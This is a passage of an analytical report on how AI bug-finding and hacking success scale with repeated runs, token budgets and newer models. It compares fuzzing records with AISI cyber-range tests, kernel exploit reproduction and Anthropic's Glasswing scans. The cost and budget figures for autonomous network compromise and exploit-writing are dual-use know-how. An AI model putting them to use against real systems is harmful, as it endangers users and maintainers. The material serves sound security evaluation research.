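Across the ten runs, 55 findings were reported by only one run each. Dividing 55 by 10, as in the Good–Turing estimate, gives an average of 5.5 new findings from the last run. At about $161 per run, each finding in the first run cost about $1.20, and each new finding in the tenth cost about $29.

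One run found 134 locations on average, two runs found about 166, five about 208 and ten 243. Over this range, each doubling added about the same number of locations (32 from one run to two, 35 from five to ten), which is the logarithmic curve. This growth cannot continue for long, since the model judges the same 8,115 entries in every run. Using a formula from ecology, Wu and colleagues estimate that unlimited runs would find about 302 locations. The same kind of formula gave an estimate that was much too low for Böhme's fuzzing of libjpeg-turbo, so the real limit may be higher.

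Repeating the scan helped a lot with the part of the search that depended on the model's judgement, but it could not find vulnerabilities that never reached the model. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow with 21 vulnerabilities that other people later found and disclosed. The rules never picked out 14 of them, and a filter removed two more, so 16 never reached the model. Of the remaining five, a typical run reported one, and the ten runs together reported four.

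### Retrying known flaws in the Linux kernel

Repeated runs stopped helping soonest in a test where the agents already knew roughly where the flaw was. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 vulnerabilities from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent received the patch that fixed it and the kernel from just before the fix, and had to write a program that crashed that kernel.

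Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent reproduced 56 of the flaws in one run and 52 in a second, for a combined 63 different flaws. The researchers then retried only the flaws it had missed both times. The third attempt added one, bringing the total to 64, and further attempts added none.

If the agent had had a 54% chance of reproducing each flaw in every run, two runs would have reproduced about 79 of them and three runs about 90. Instead, the agent got the same result both times for most flaws, reproducing 45 in both runs and 37 in neither. Race conditions, which occur only when two operations happen in a particular order or at nearly the same moment, explain some of the difference. In the first run, the agent reproduced 49 of 76 ordinary flaws but only 7 of 24 race conditions. Retrying gives the agent another chance to guess the timing but doesn't improve its reasoning about it.

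The first run cost about $400, or $7 for each flaw it reproduced. At the study's average costs, retrying only its 44 failures would have cost about $240, or $34 for each of the seven flaws reproduced on the second attempt. The third attempt, which reproduced one more flaw, would have cost about $220.

These results concern proving a flaw that someone has already found. An agent that must also locate the flaw has more ways to fail by bad luck, so it may gain more from a third or fourth attempt.

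### Comparing the curves

The table compares what the second run added with what a later doubling of the number of runs added.

| Study | What it counts | From one run to two | Later doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paina and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | all distinct findings | 43% | 31% (5 runs to 10) |
| Wu and colleagues, Pillow | locations judged to be flaws | 24% | 17% (5 runs to 10) |
| Pu and colleagues, Linux kernel | known flaws reproduced | 17% | 2% (2 runs to 4 or more) |

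The kernel curve levels off after three attempts, the Pillow curve is roughly logarithmic, and the Luna curve fits a power law. The number of possible findings increases in the same order. The kernel agent had 100 fixed targets, and the model in the Pillow study answered thousands of yes-or-no questions. Luna could report anything it considered a bug in more than a million lines of code, so it rarely ran out of things to report. Wu and colleagues saw a similar contrast on Pillow itself, where ten runs of OpenAI's Codex security scanner, which structures its search differently, overlapped with each other much less than ten runs of their own system did.

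Cantina's *What we learned hunting for bugs in over 1500 codebases with AI* gives a more optimistic figure, though the company is describing its own product. Across 1,610 runs of its bug-finding agent, Apex, doubling the computing power yielded about 40% more findings. That implies an exponent of log 1.4 ÷ log 2 ≈ 0.49, so doubling the findings takes about four times as much computing power. Cantina's fitted curve has a slightly higher exponent, 0.54, which means that doubling the computing power yields 45% more findings, and doubling the findings takes about 3.6 times as much computing power.

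Cantina measured longer runs rather than repeated ones. An agent in a long run can build on its earlier work and move on to code it hasn't examined, so part of the gain probably resembles the gain from splitting a project into passes. Cantina also counts a finding as valid when it passes Apex's own automated check. Even so, 24% of the long runs showed a clear ceiling, and 74% were still following a power law when they stopped.

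The company calls its agent "near-deterministic" because the number of serious findings varied by only 5% or 6% across three identical runs. Similar counts do not show that the runs found the same bugs. The number of findings in the ten Pillow runs also varied by about 5%, but fewer than a quarter of the distinct findings appeared in every run.

### Why copies share blind spots

Suppose a program has two bugs. One model finds the first bug in 90% of its runs and the second in 10%, and another model has these rates reversed. Either model finds one bug per run on average. Two runs of the first model find the first bug 99% of the time but the second only 19% of the time, for an average of 1.18 bugs. Running each model once does much better, finding each bug 91% of the time, for an average of 1.82 bugs.

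How much this matters depends on how uneven a model's chances are. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026) ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 public vulnerabilities, for a total of 25,000 trials. They then tried to predict the results from a few general strengths of each model and a few general difficulties of each vulnerability.

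The number of successes in ten runs varied more than it would if the runs were independent trials with the predicted chance of success. The researchers describe this extra variation with a number κ, which is lower when the variation is greater, and estimate κ at about 6.8. In the standard form of the beta-binomial model, that makes the variance over ten runs about 2.2 times as large as for independent trials. For a vulnerability that a model should find half the time, the chance of ten misses in a row rises from 0.1% to 1.8%.

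Separate runs can't influence each other, so the excess variation probably arises because some vulnerabilities are unusually easy or hard for a particular model, given its general ability. Extra copies of that model have the same weakness. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found similar excess variation outside security, in a mathematics test and a test of how well agents use tools.

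The model that did best in a single scan found an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities. To have at least an 80% chance of finding 45, a buyer would need to spend $41 on repeated scans with that model, or less than $1 on scans with a mixture of cheap ones. The cheap models differ from one another and also cost less per scan, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. The researchers also chose vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others, which favours any strategy that uses many scans. The forty-fold saving is therefore unlikely to carry over to ordinary software.

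A later benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), makes a fairer comparison. It gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing 95 known vulnerabilities and ran each model four times. Four scans with the best model found 65 of the vulnerabilities. One scan with each of the top four models found 68 on average, even though the other three were individually weaker than the best. Twelve scans divided among three cheap models found 70 and cost $66, about half as much as the best model's four scans. All of the researchers had ties to AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection and whose system originally found all 95 flaws.

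With the number of scans held equal, varied scans found three more vulnerabilities, a gain of about 5%. With the same background information about the code, all forty scans together still missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities, nine of them in C programs. The researchers suggest that the evidence for a flaw in C often lies in code outside the files the model sees, which would affect every model in the test.

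Different models miss many of the same bugs even when they can look at the whole project. Paina and colleagues checked how often other models found the bugs on their list, depending on how many of nine Luna scans had found them. Another model found a bug 87% of the time when all nine scans had found it and 5% of the time when none had. If each model had found a random selection of the bugs within each type, both rates would have been between 12% and 17%.

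Bugs that appear only in a specific environment made up 10.8% of human maintainers' fixes but only 4.7% of the agents' findings. Bugs that someone has to notice in displayed output made up 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the findings. The agents mostly read code, so giving them a way to use the software as people do may help more with such bugs than buying a different model.

The value of variety also depends on the task. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares 24 combinations of model and software, with two scans each. Together the 48 scans found 776 distinct defects, 265 of them security flaws. The most productive combination averaged 312 findings per scan, about 40% as many. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, reports a smaller advantage from combining several models, which made detection 10% to 12% more accurate than the average single model.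 The average is a fairly weak baseline, because a buyer could choose the best model.

On Pillow, using different models added almost nothing. Wu and colleagues gave the same 8,115 entries to six other models, including some that cost more than five times as much per run. One GPT-5 mini run covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 found, about the same as the overlap between two GPT-5 mini runs. Ten runs covered between 97% and 99% of the findings of the stronger models with comparable output, and no model had more than four findings of its own. The models had less room to differ because they all answered the same narrow questions, and the rules already determined most of what a different model could contribute in an open search, such as where to look.

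### Whether the extra findings are true or important

The rare findings added by repeated runs are, on average, less useful than those every run reports. In the Muse Spark scans, an average single run contained about one bug from the maintainers' list for every 20 distinct findings. Among the findings that the other four scans added, the rate was about one in 28. The five scans together had nearly twice as many findings as one scan but only 68% more of the known bugs.

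A finding that matches nothing on the list can still be real. Paina and colleagues had a panel of language models check samples from nine of the models by trying to demonstrate each reported bug. The panel confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings it could decide on. The rate was lower for Muse Spark, which reported the most findings per scan. Of the 100 findings in its sample, the panel confirmed 65, rejected 27 and could not decide on 8.

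The share of false findings has to rise if the union keeps growing. A program with 5,000 real bugs can supply at most 5,000 correct distinct findings, so a union of 15,000 would contain at least 10,000 false ones. Nobody knows how many real bugs these projects contain, so it is impossible to say when this limit would begin to matter. But because the number is finite, the endless growth in the stable-beta model can apply only to the findings agents report, not to the real bugs they find.

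One remedy is to keep only the findings that several runs report. In an average Luna scan, about 7% of the findings matched the maintainers' list, compared with 10.5% of the findings that all ten scans reported. But this filter also discards the rare findings that repeated scans are meant to catch, some of which are real. In HoF-Bench, when a model found a vulnerability in at least one of four scans, it missed the same vulnerability in another scan 62% of the time.

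Checking whether runs agree also does little to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. As the reference, they used the output of a conventional code analyser sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 model findings that the analyser had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the analyser had not reported, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

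A finding can be wrong even if every run reports it. One application contained a function that looked as if it sent a user's text to a database, which would have allowed an attacker to insert database commands, but it only printed the text and returned an empty list. All 25 runs wrongly reported a vulnerability there. In another application, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that the analyser had missed and that was probably real. Since every run reported both findings, they could be told apart by running the code but not by counting votes.

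Checking findings in this way removes many of them. When Wu and colleagues used their system on 14 other projects, it tried to confirm 2,125 findings by building and running the software. It rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable, and obtained direct evidence, such as a crash, for 644. Another 808 findings were still waiting to be tested. The additional findings from the repeated Pillow runs were never checked this way, so the $29 for each new finding in the tenth run is the cost of an unconfirmed finding and doesn't include the cost of checking it.

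It is less clear whether later findings are also less serious. Cantina reports that the mix of severity ratings hardly changes over a long run. Critical findings made up between 5% and 11% of the findings in each tenth of the work, though high-severity findings fell from 34% in the first tenth to 23% in the last. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* notes that, judging by what maintainers say, models usually overstate severity, partly because they lack information about some of the other protections around a flaw.

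Maintainers may not consider a real bug worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly maintainers had been fixing old bugs, that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would still be there ten years later.

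## Larger token budgets and newer models

A single run with a larger token budget is serial effort, unlike repeated runs, because every step can use what earlier steps found. An agent that uses a million tokens to learn how a program reads its input can use the next million to test that code. Ten short runs would each have to learn it again, and all ten might stop before they began testing. But a long run can also get stuck on an early mistake, while a fresh run starts over with a new guess.

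A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, often around 200,000 tokens. During a run of 50 million tokens, the agent's software therefore has the model summarise the earlier part of the record of its work whenever that record becomes too long, then continues from the summary. Since the model rereads the record at each step, most of the tokens in a long run are usually text it has already read.

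### One long attempt or ten short ones

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared giving the total budget to one attempt with splitting it equally among ten. They counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts pull ahead |
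|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 0.2 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

An exam question needs little groundwork, so fresh attempts soon become worthwhile. In the other three benchmarks, the agent uses tools and builds on its own results, and ten attempts do better only near the largest budget tested. Searching a program for flaws is more like the tasks in those three benchmarks.

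The comparison is probably biased toward the short attempts, because the software ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, most failed runs ended this way, with part of their budget unspent. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison on hacking tasks, so the best split for vulnerability search is still unknown.

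### Success and the logarithm of tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* provides the clearest evidence on larger budgets for hacking. It reports joint work with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Each organisation used its own private exercises, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a test system. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round of model output and tool results.

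Models from November 2025 benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than such tests usually allow, while older models gained less and tended to level off early. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate would rise by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At this rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

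The runs are still cheap. The average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If cost rose in proportion, a run 25 times as long would average about $250. Exponential cost is a weaker barrier when runs start this cheap, at least for someone interested in a single valuable target.

McFadyen and colleagues later analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 such exercises, with five attempts at each. They found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, which seems to conflict with the early levelling-off of older models. But their test for "still improving" is lenient. A model passes if its gain over the last doubling of tokens is equivalent to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are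 enough to pass.

### Why no single task needs to follow the curve

In one attempt at one exercise, the score is zero until the agent succeeds and one afterwards, so the discovery curve is a single step. Averaging several attempts at the same exercise gives a rising curve that levels off, much like the curve for a single bug in fuzzing. The average score rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the token budget only when it is taken over many exercises.

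Suppose five exercises take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens to solve. Each doubling of the budget then solves one more, so the number solved grows with the logarithm of the budget. But any one exercise goes from unsolved to solved at a single doubling, and the other doublings make no difference to it.

Real exercises seem to vary in roughly this way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, though with a lot of scatter. A benchmark whose tasks would take a person anywhere from minutes to many hours therefore contains tasks that need very different numbers of tokens, and each increase in the budget brings more of them within reach.

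This is the log-even spread from Böhme and Falk's simulation, with exercises in place of bugs. The slope therefore depends partly on the choice of exercises in the benchmark. If AISI replaced half its short exercises with day-long ones, the same model would have a flatter curve at small budgets and a steeper one at large budgets. As in the 2020 fuzzing data, each attempt ends at its first success, so the curve does not measure how many more tokens it would take to find a second flaw in the same program.

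### Cost per success

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. The table shows an invented example with 100 attempts at difficult tasks. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches its spending limit. For simplicity, the new successes in each row occur exactly at that row's limit.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
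|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $2 | 10 | $199 | $20 |
| $5 | 30 | $469 | $16 |
| $10 | 40 | $819 | $20 |
| $20 | 43 | $1,419 | $33 |

At a very low token limit, almost every attempt stops before it can succeed, so nearly all the money is wasted. Raising the limit lets many attempts finish, and the cost per success falls. At even higher limits, most of the attempts still running will fail because the agent has made a fatal error or cannot solve the problem. Extending them adds cost but few successes, so the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular both saw the cost per success fall and then rise on difficult tasks.

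The average understates the cost of late successes. In the example, raising the limit from $5 to $10 costs another $350 and adds ten successes, or $35 each. Starting new attempts with a $5 limit instead would cost about $16 per success.

Data from Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, allow the same calculation for a real agent. They ran models three times on each of 39 exercises from Cybench, a public collection of hacking-competition problems, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and worked out what each model would have achieved with a limit of $0.80. At the lower limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, would have succeeded in about 89 of its 117 attempts for $30, or 34 cents per success. Raising the limit to $2.10 added 12 successes for another $18, or about $1.54 each.

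Stopping at the dip and restarting saves tokens only if a fresh short attempt has some chance of solving the same problem. The late successes may instead come from long tasks that no short attempt could finish. A searcher who will take any bug should set the budget near the dip, while one who needs a particular difficult flaw may need a much larger budget.

### Budgets that added little

More tokens do not always help. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government institutes from several countries ran on two open models, called Model E and Model F. Each model made ten attempts at every exercise in Cybench and in Intercode, an easier collection. Both models' performance leveled off before one million tokens.

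When the testers doubled Model E's token limit on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million, its success rate barely changed, even though about 81% of its failed attempts had ended at the lower limit. Reaching the limit is therefore poor evidence that a higher one would help, because an agent that keeps repeating itself reaches it too. Model F usually gave up long before it ran out of tokens.

Kassianik and colleagues also found that most models gained little on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, such as commands run or scripts executed. The exception was DeepSeek v4 Flash, which continued to solve exercises after more than 800 calls.

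Part of this flattening comes from the spending limit. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 24 calls and about 81 cents per attempt, or 3.4 cents per call, so $2.10 would pay for only about 60 calls. Its curve was still rising steeply when measured in dollars, from 56% of the exercises solved with a limit of 80 cents to 74% with the full budget. GPT-5.5's curve flattened because it had already solved 92% at 80 cents and had little left to gain. DeepSeek v4 Flash cost about a tenth as much per call as Opus, so it could search far longer for the same money.

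A flat curve can thus mean that the model is stuck, that it has solved nearly everything, or that the test ended too soon. Only the first counts as diminishing returns to a larger budget.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to compromise in many steps. The Last Ones, which simulates a small company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A project that capped its runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, however many runs it made.

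AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues examined how the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones grew with the token budget. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled at a low level, while Mythos Preview had levelled off with most steps completed. These results concern breaking into networks with known weaknesses, not finding new flaws in software. The two ranges also have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

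### How newer models move the curve

AISI measures progress between models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon on its hacking exercises was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend. The estimates for the newest models are rough, because only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more.

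A larger budget also lengthens the horizon. For the best models, a 20-fold increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. At one doubling every 4.7 months, progress in models would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold gain (2.8 doublings). How much a larger budget appears to help depends on the measure, because the share of tasks solved rises with the logarithm of the budget, while the length of the longest manageable task grows more like a power of it.

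Newer models make better use of large token budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Tests with small budgets therefore underestimate both what the newest models can do and how quickly models are improving.

McFadyen and colleagues separate the improvement into three parts. Newer models solve tasks that older ones could not, succeed more often on the tasks they can solve, and use fewer tokens on some of them. All three gains appear in the hacking exercises. Solving new tasks changes a model's curve, while using fewer tokens only moves the model along it. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

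The most recent example is Zero Energy, which AISI built as its hardest range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the cost:

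| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6 Astra seems able to do things that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, while GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be more efficient, since it cut the cost by about 60%. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so some of the saving may not be real.

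Cheaper models catch up to the strongest models' earlier performance fairly quickly. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed as well as closed models had four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will soon match closed models' more recent jumps.

Xint, a security company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, describes in *The falling cost of a hack* how it tried seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The flaw was not in the models' training data. At first, a 25-hour run of the best model cost $350 and did not find it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

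The tenfold fall in cost between July and September comes from a single case reported by a vendor. Xint dates the failed search to May in one place and to eight months earlier in another, so the overall pace is uncertain. The price of one successful run can also understate the cost per success, which is about $20 if a $4 run succeeds one time in five. Still, luck can't plausibly explain the change from a $350 failure to a routine $4 success, so if the September result is repeatable, a newer model did more here than a much larger budget for the old one.

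### From known tasks to unknown flaws

Every target in these exercises has a solution, but an agent searching real software may spend its whole budget on code that has no exploitable flaw. If a run on one file costs $4 and always finds the flaw when there is one, but only one file in a hundred has one, each find costs about $400. Nobody knows that proportion in advance, and it falls as developers fix the flaws that earlier searches found.

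The agent also receives feedback in the exercises when it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues tested the value of such feedback outside hacking. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25 percentage points when it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the feedback made no statistically clear difference. In bug search, a crash or a sanitizer report provides similar feedback for memory errors. A flaw in a program's access rules may cause no visible fault, so an agent can easily dismiss a real flaw or report a harmless one.

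Irregular's FrontierCyber tests come closer to an open-ended search. They use real software and hardware without planted flaws, and some challenges require the agent to find an unreported vulnerability. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and that its successful runs cost substantially less, although the price per token was the same. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that the older model had missed, some of them in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

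## Records from large bug-finding programmes

Some organisations search real software for years and record every bug they find. By comparison, most fuzzing experiments end within days, and AI tests use exercises with known solutions. The organisations' records cover far more bugs than any experiment, but they are harder to interpret because they show bugs found over time rather than per unit of effort, and because developers keep changing the software during the search.

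### Bursts and quiet periods in OSS-Fuzz

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, collected 23,907 bug reports that Google's fuzzing service filed for 316 open-source projects between May 2016 and October 2020. For many of the projects with the most bugs, the running total hardly rises for a long stretch, then jumps, then flattens again. Neither a logarithmic curve nor a power law has this shape, since under both, new finds become steadily less frequent.

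New code causes many of the bursts. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Fuzzers often catch such bugs quickly. In Ding and Le Goues' data, the median time from a bug's introduction to its detection was five days. That figure covers only the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, so it doesn't measure how many remain undetected.

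A new harness has a similar effect on old code. Google (2024) used AI to write new harnesses for projects that it was already fuzzing. One of these harnesses exposed a vulnerability that was probably two decades old and that the existing harnesses could not have found. In cJSON, a JSON library, an AI-written harness found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a harness. A fuzzer can execute every line of a function and still miss a bug that appears only with a particular setting.

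Some bugs also hide others. If a parser crashes on almost every input at the same early point, the fuzzer hardly reaches the code behind that point until someone fixes the crash. Of the bugs OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem, it labelled 11% "fuzz blocker". Developers took a median of 12 days to fix a blocker, compared with 4 days for other bugs. Fixing a blocker can let the fuzzer find a batch of new bugs.

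The service's scheduler exaggerates the pattern by giving more machine time to harnesses whose coverage is growing, which makes the bursts steeper and the quiet periods flatter. A month may therefore be quiet partly because few machines were searching.

Ding and Le Goues report that detection times follow an exponential distribution, and they connect this with the exponential growth in the effort fuzzing requires. The two ideas are nearly opposite, because exponential detection times mean that every bug has the same chance of being found each day, whereas the effort grows exponentially when some bugs are far more likely to be found than others.

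The data don't seem to fit an exponential distribution. Ding and Le Goues's statistical test gave a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁸, and in the standard form of that test, such a small value is strong evidence against the proposed distribution. With a median of five days, an exponential distribution would leave about 1% of bugs undetected after 32 days. But half of the reproducible timeouts (inputs that make a program hang) took longer than that, and those alone were about 6% of all the bugs. A wide spread of probabilities would produce such a long tail of slow finds.

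### A million fuzzing sessions

Shirai and colleagues followed 878 OSS-Fuzz projects through about 1.12 million sessions. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found at least one bug. The last column of the table shows the share the k/t law would predict from the first session.

| Session | Projects with a find | k/t law |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36% | 36% |
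| 2nd | 20% | 18% |
| 26th | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.2% | 0.04% by the 1,000th |

The first sessions mostly find bugs that were there before the project joined. As these run out, the share of sessions that find a bug drops quickly, then almost stops falling. Even after several years, at a rate of 2.2%, a project that runs one session a day has about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

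On unchanging software, a steady rate like this would mean linear returns. The more likely explanation is that developers supply new bugs about as fast as the fuzzers find them. Coverage changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug and in only 39% of those that didn't. In 28% of the successful sessions it went down, which typically happens when developers add a lot of code that the fuzzer hasn't reached yet. (This comparison rests on 5,465 bug reports, about a ninth of the total, because Shirai and colleagues could match only those to coverage data for exactly the same version of the code.)

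Some of the old bugs may also remain to be found, because a thousand daily sessions of ten minutes each add up to only about a week of fuzzing.

Shirai and colleagues also found that median coverage across projects rose steadily with the number of sessions. Within a typical project, however, coverage barely correlated with the number of sessions. Only projects that joined early have reached two thousand sessions, so some of the overall rise may come from which projects remain in the sample. In mbedtls, a cryptography library, the fuzzers executed about the same number of lines throughout while the library grew.

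### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on the same engine

Google uses two automated tools to search for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and Big Sleep is the AI agent that found the SQLite bug in 2024. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares their reports from April to September 2026. Both tools concentrate on newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, some of which start testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with a prompt to review the latest changes and write a test case for any bug it finds.

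| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 316 | 441 |
| Classified as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Which tool appears to be ahead depends on the row. Big Sleep's larger total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports include many duplicates, because the system that files them distinguishes crashes by their location in the program, and one bug can cause crashes in several places. Groß cites a report that the system closed the day it was filed, without any developer touching it. Another report had probably described the same bug, and the fix for that one removed both crashes.

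Groß therefore counts a vulnerability as actionable only if at least one fix refers to it and nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. Big Sleep leads by eight on that measure, which is small enough to be chance, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie.

Groß first measured the overlap between the tools using the bug tracker, which suggests that both tools reported 25% of the specific bugs. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once a bug reported by one tool is fixed, the other tool can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both approaches could find in principle. This gave an overlap of roughly 60%.

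The two overlap figures imply very different levels of saturation. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method works here if the overlap is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities. Big Sleep made 45 actionable finds and Fuzzilli made 37, for a total of 82. With a 25% overlap, these are about 66 distinct vulnerabilities, about 16 of them found by both tools. Big Sleep therefore found about 44% of Fuzzilli's 37. If it also found 44% of all the vulnerabilities that existed, there were about 100, and both tools missed around 35. With a 60% overlap, the same calculation gives a total of about 54, of which both tools missed about three.

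Neither total is very reliable, because the calculation assumes that the tools' chances of finding a bug are unrelated, and the 60% comes from an older set of vulnerabilities. The calculation also leaves out bugs that neither kind of tool could find. But even at 60%, four in ten vulnerabilities were within reach of only one tool. If Fuzzilli stopped finding bugs in V8, that would show only that Fuzzilli had reached saturation there, and V8 could still contain bugs.

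The comparison leaves out cost. Google has done some work to make its fuzzing infrastructure efficient but no similar work on Big Sleep, and it has tuned neither system for the lowest cost per bug. A ratio of their costs per bug calculated now would mostly reflect how much Google has optimised each system.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to it so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models.

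The best-documented search from that time targeted the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic ran about 1,000 copies of its search set-up for less than $20,000 in total and found "several dozen" vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker disable a machine over the network. If several dozen means about 40, each find took 25 runs and cost around $500 on average. These averages don't show whether the last hundred runs found as much as the first hundred, which is information needed to plot a discovery curve.

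Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, gives the first results for the whole project. In about a month, roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, this had produced 23,019 candidates, a term that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Adding a September count from the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and the latest one from Anthropic gives a rough curve:

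| Date in 2026 | Candidates | New candidates per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 29 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 215 |

The recorded rate of discovery became about seven times faster in the autumn, whereas diminishing returns would have slowed it. The increase could come from better models, more copies of them, more projects, or the way Anthropic updates its records, which VulnCheck describes as infrequent and in bulk. The records don't show how much computing was behind each row, so nobody can tell these causes apart.

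### More spending or a better searcher

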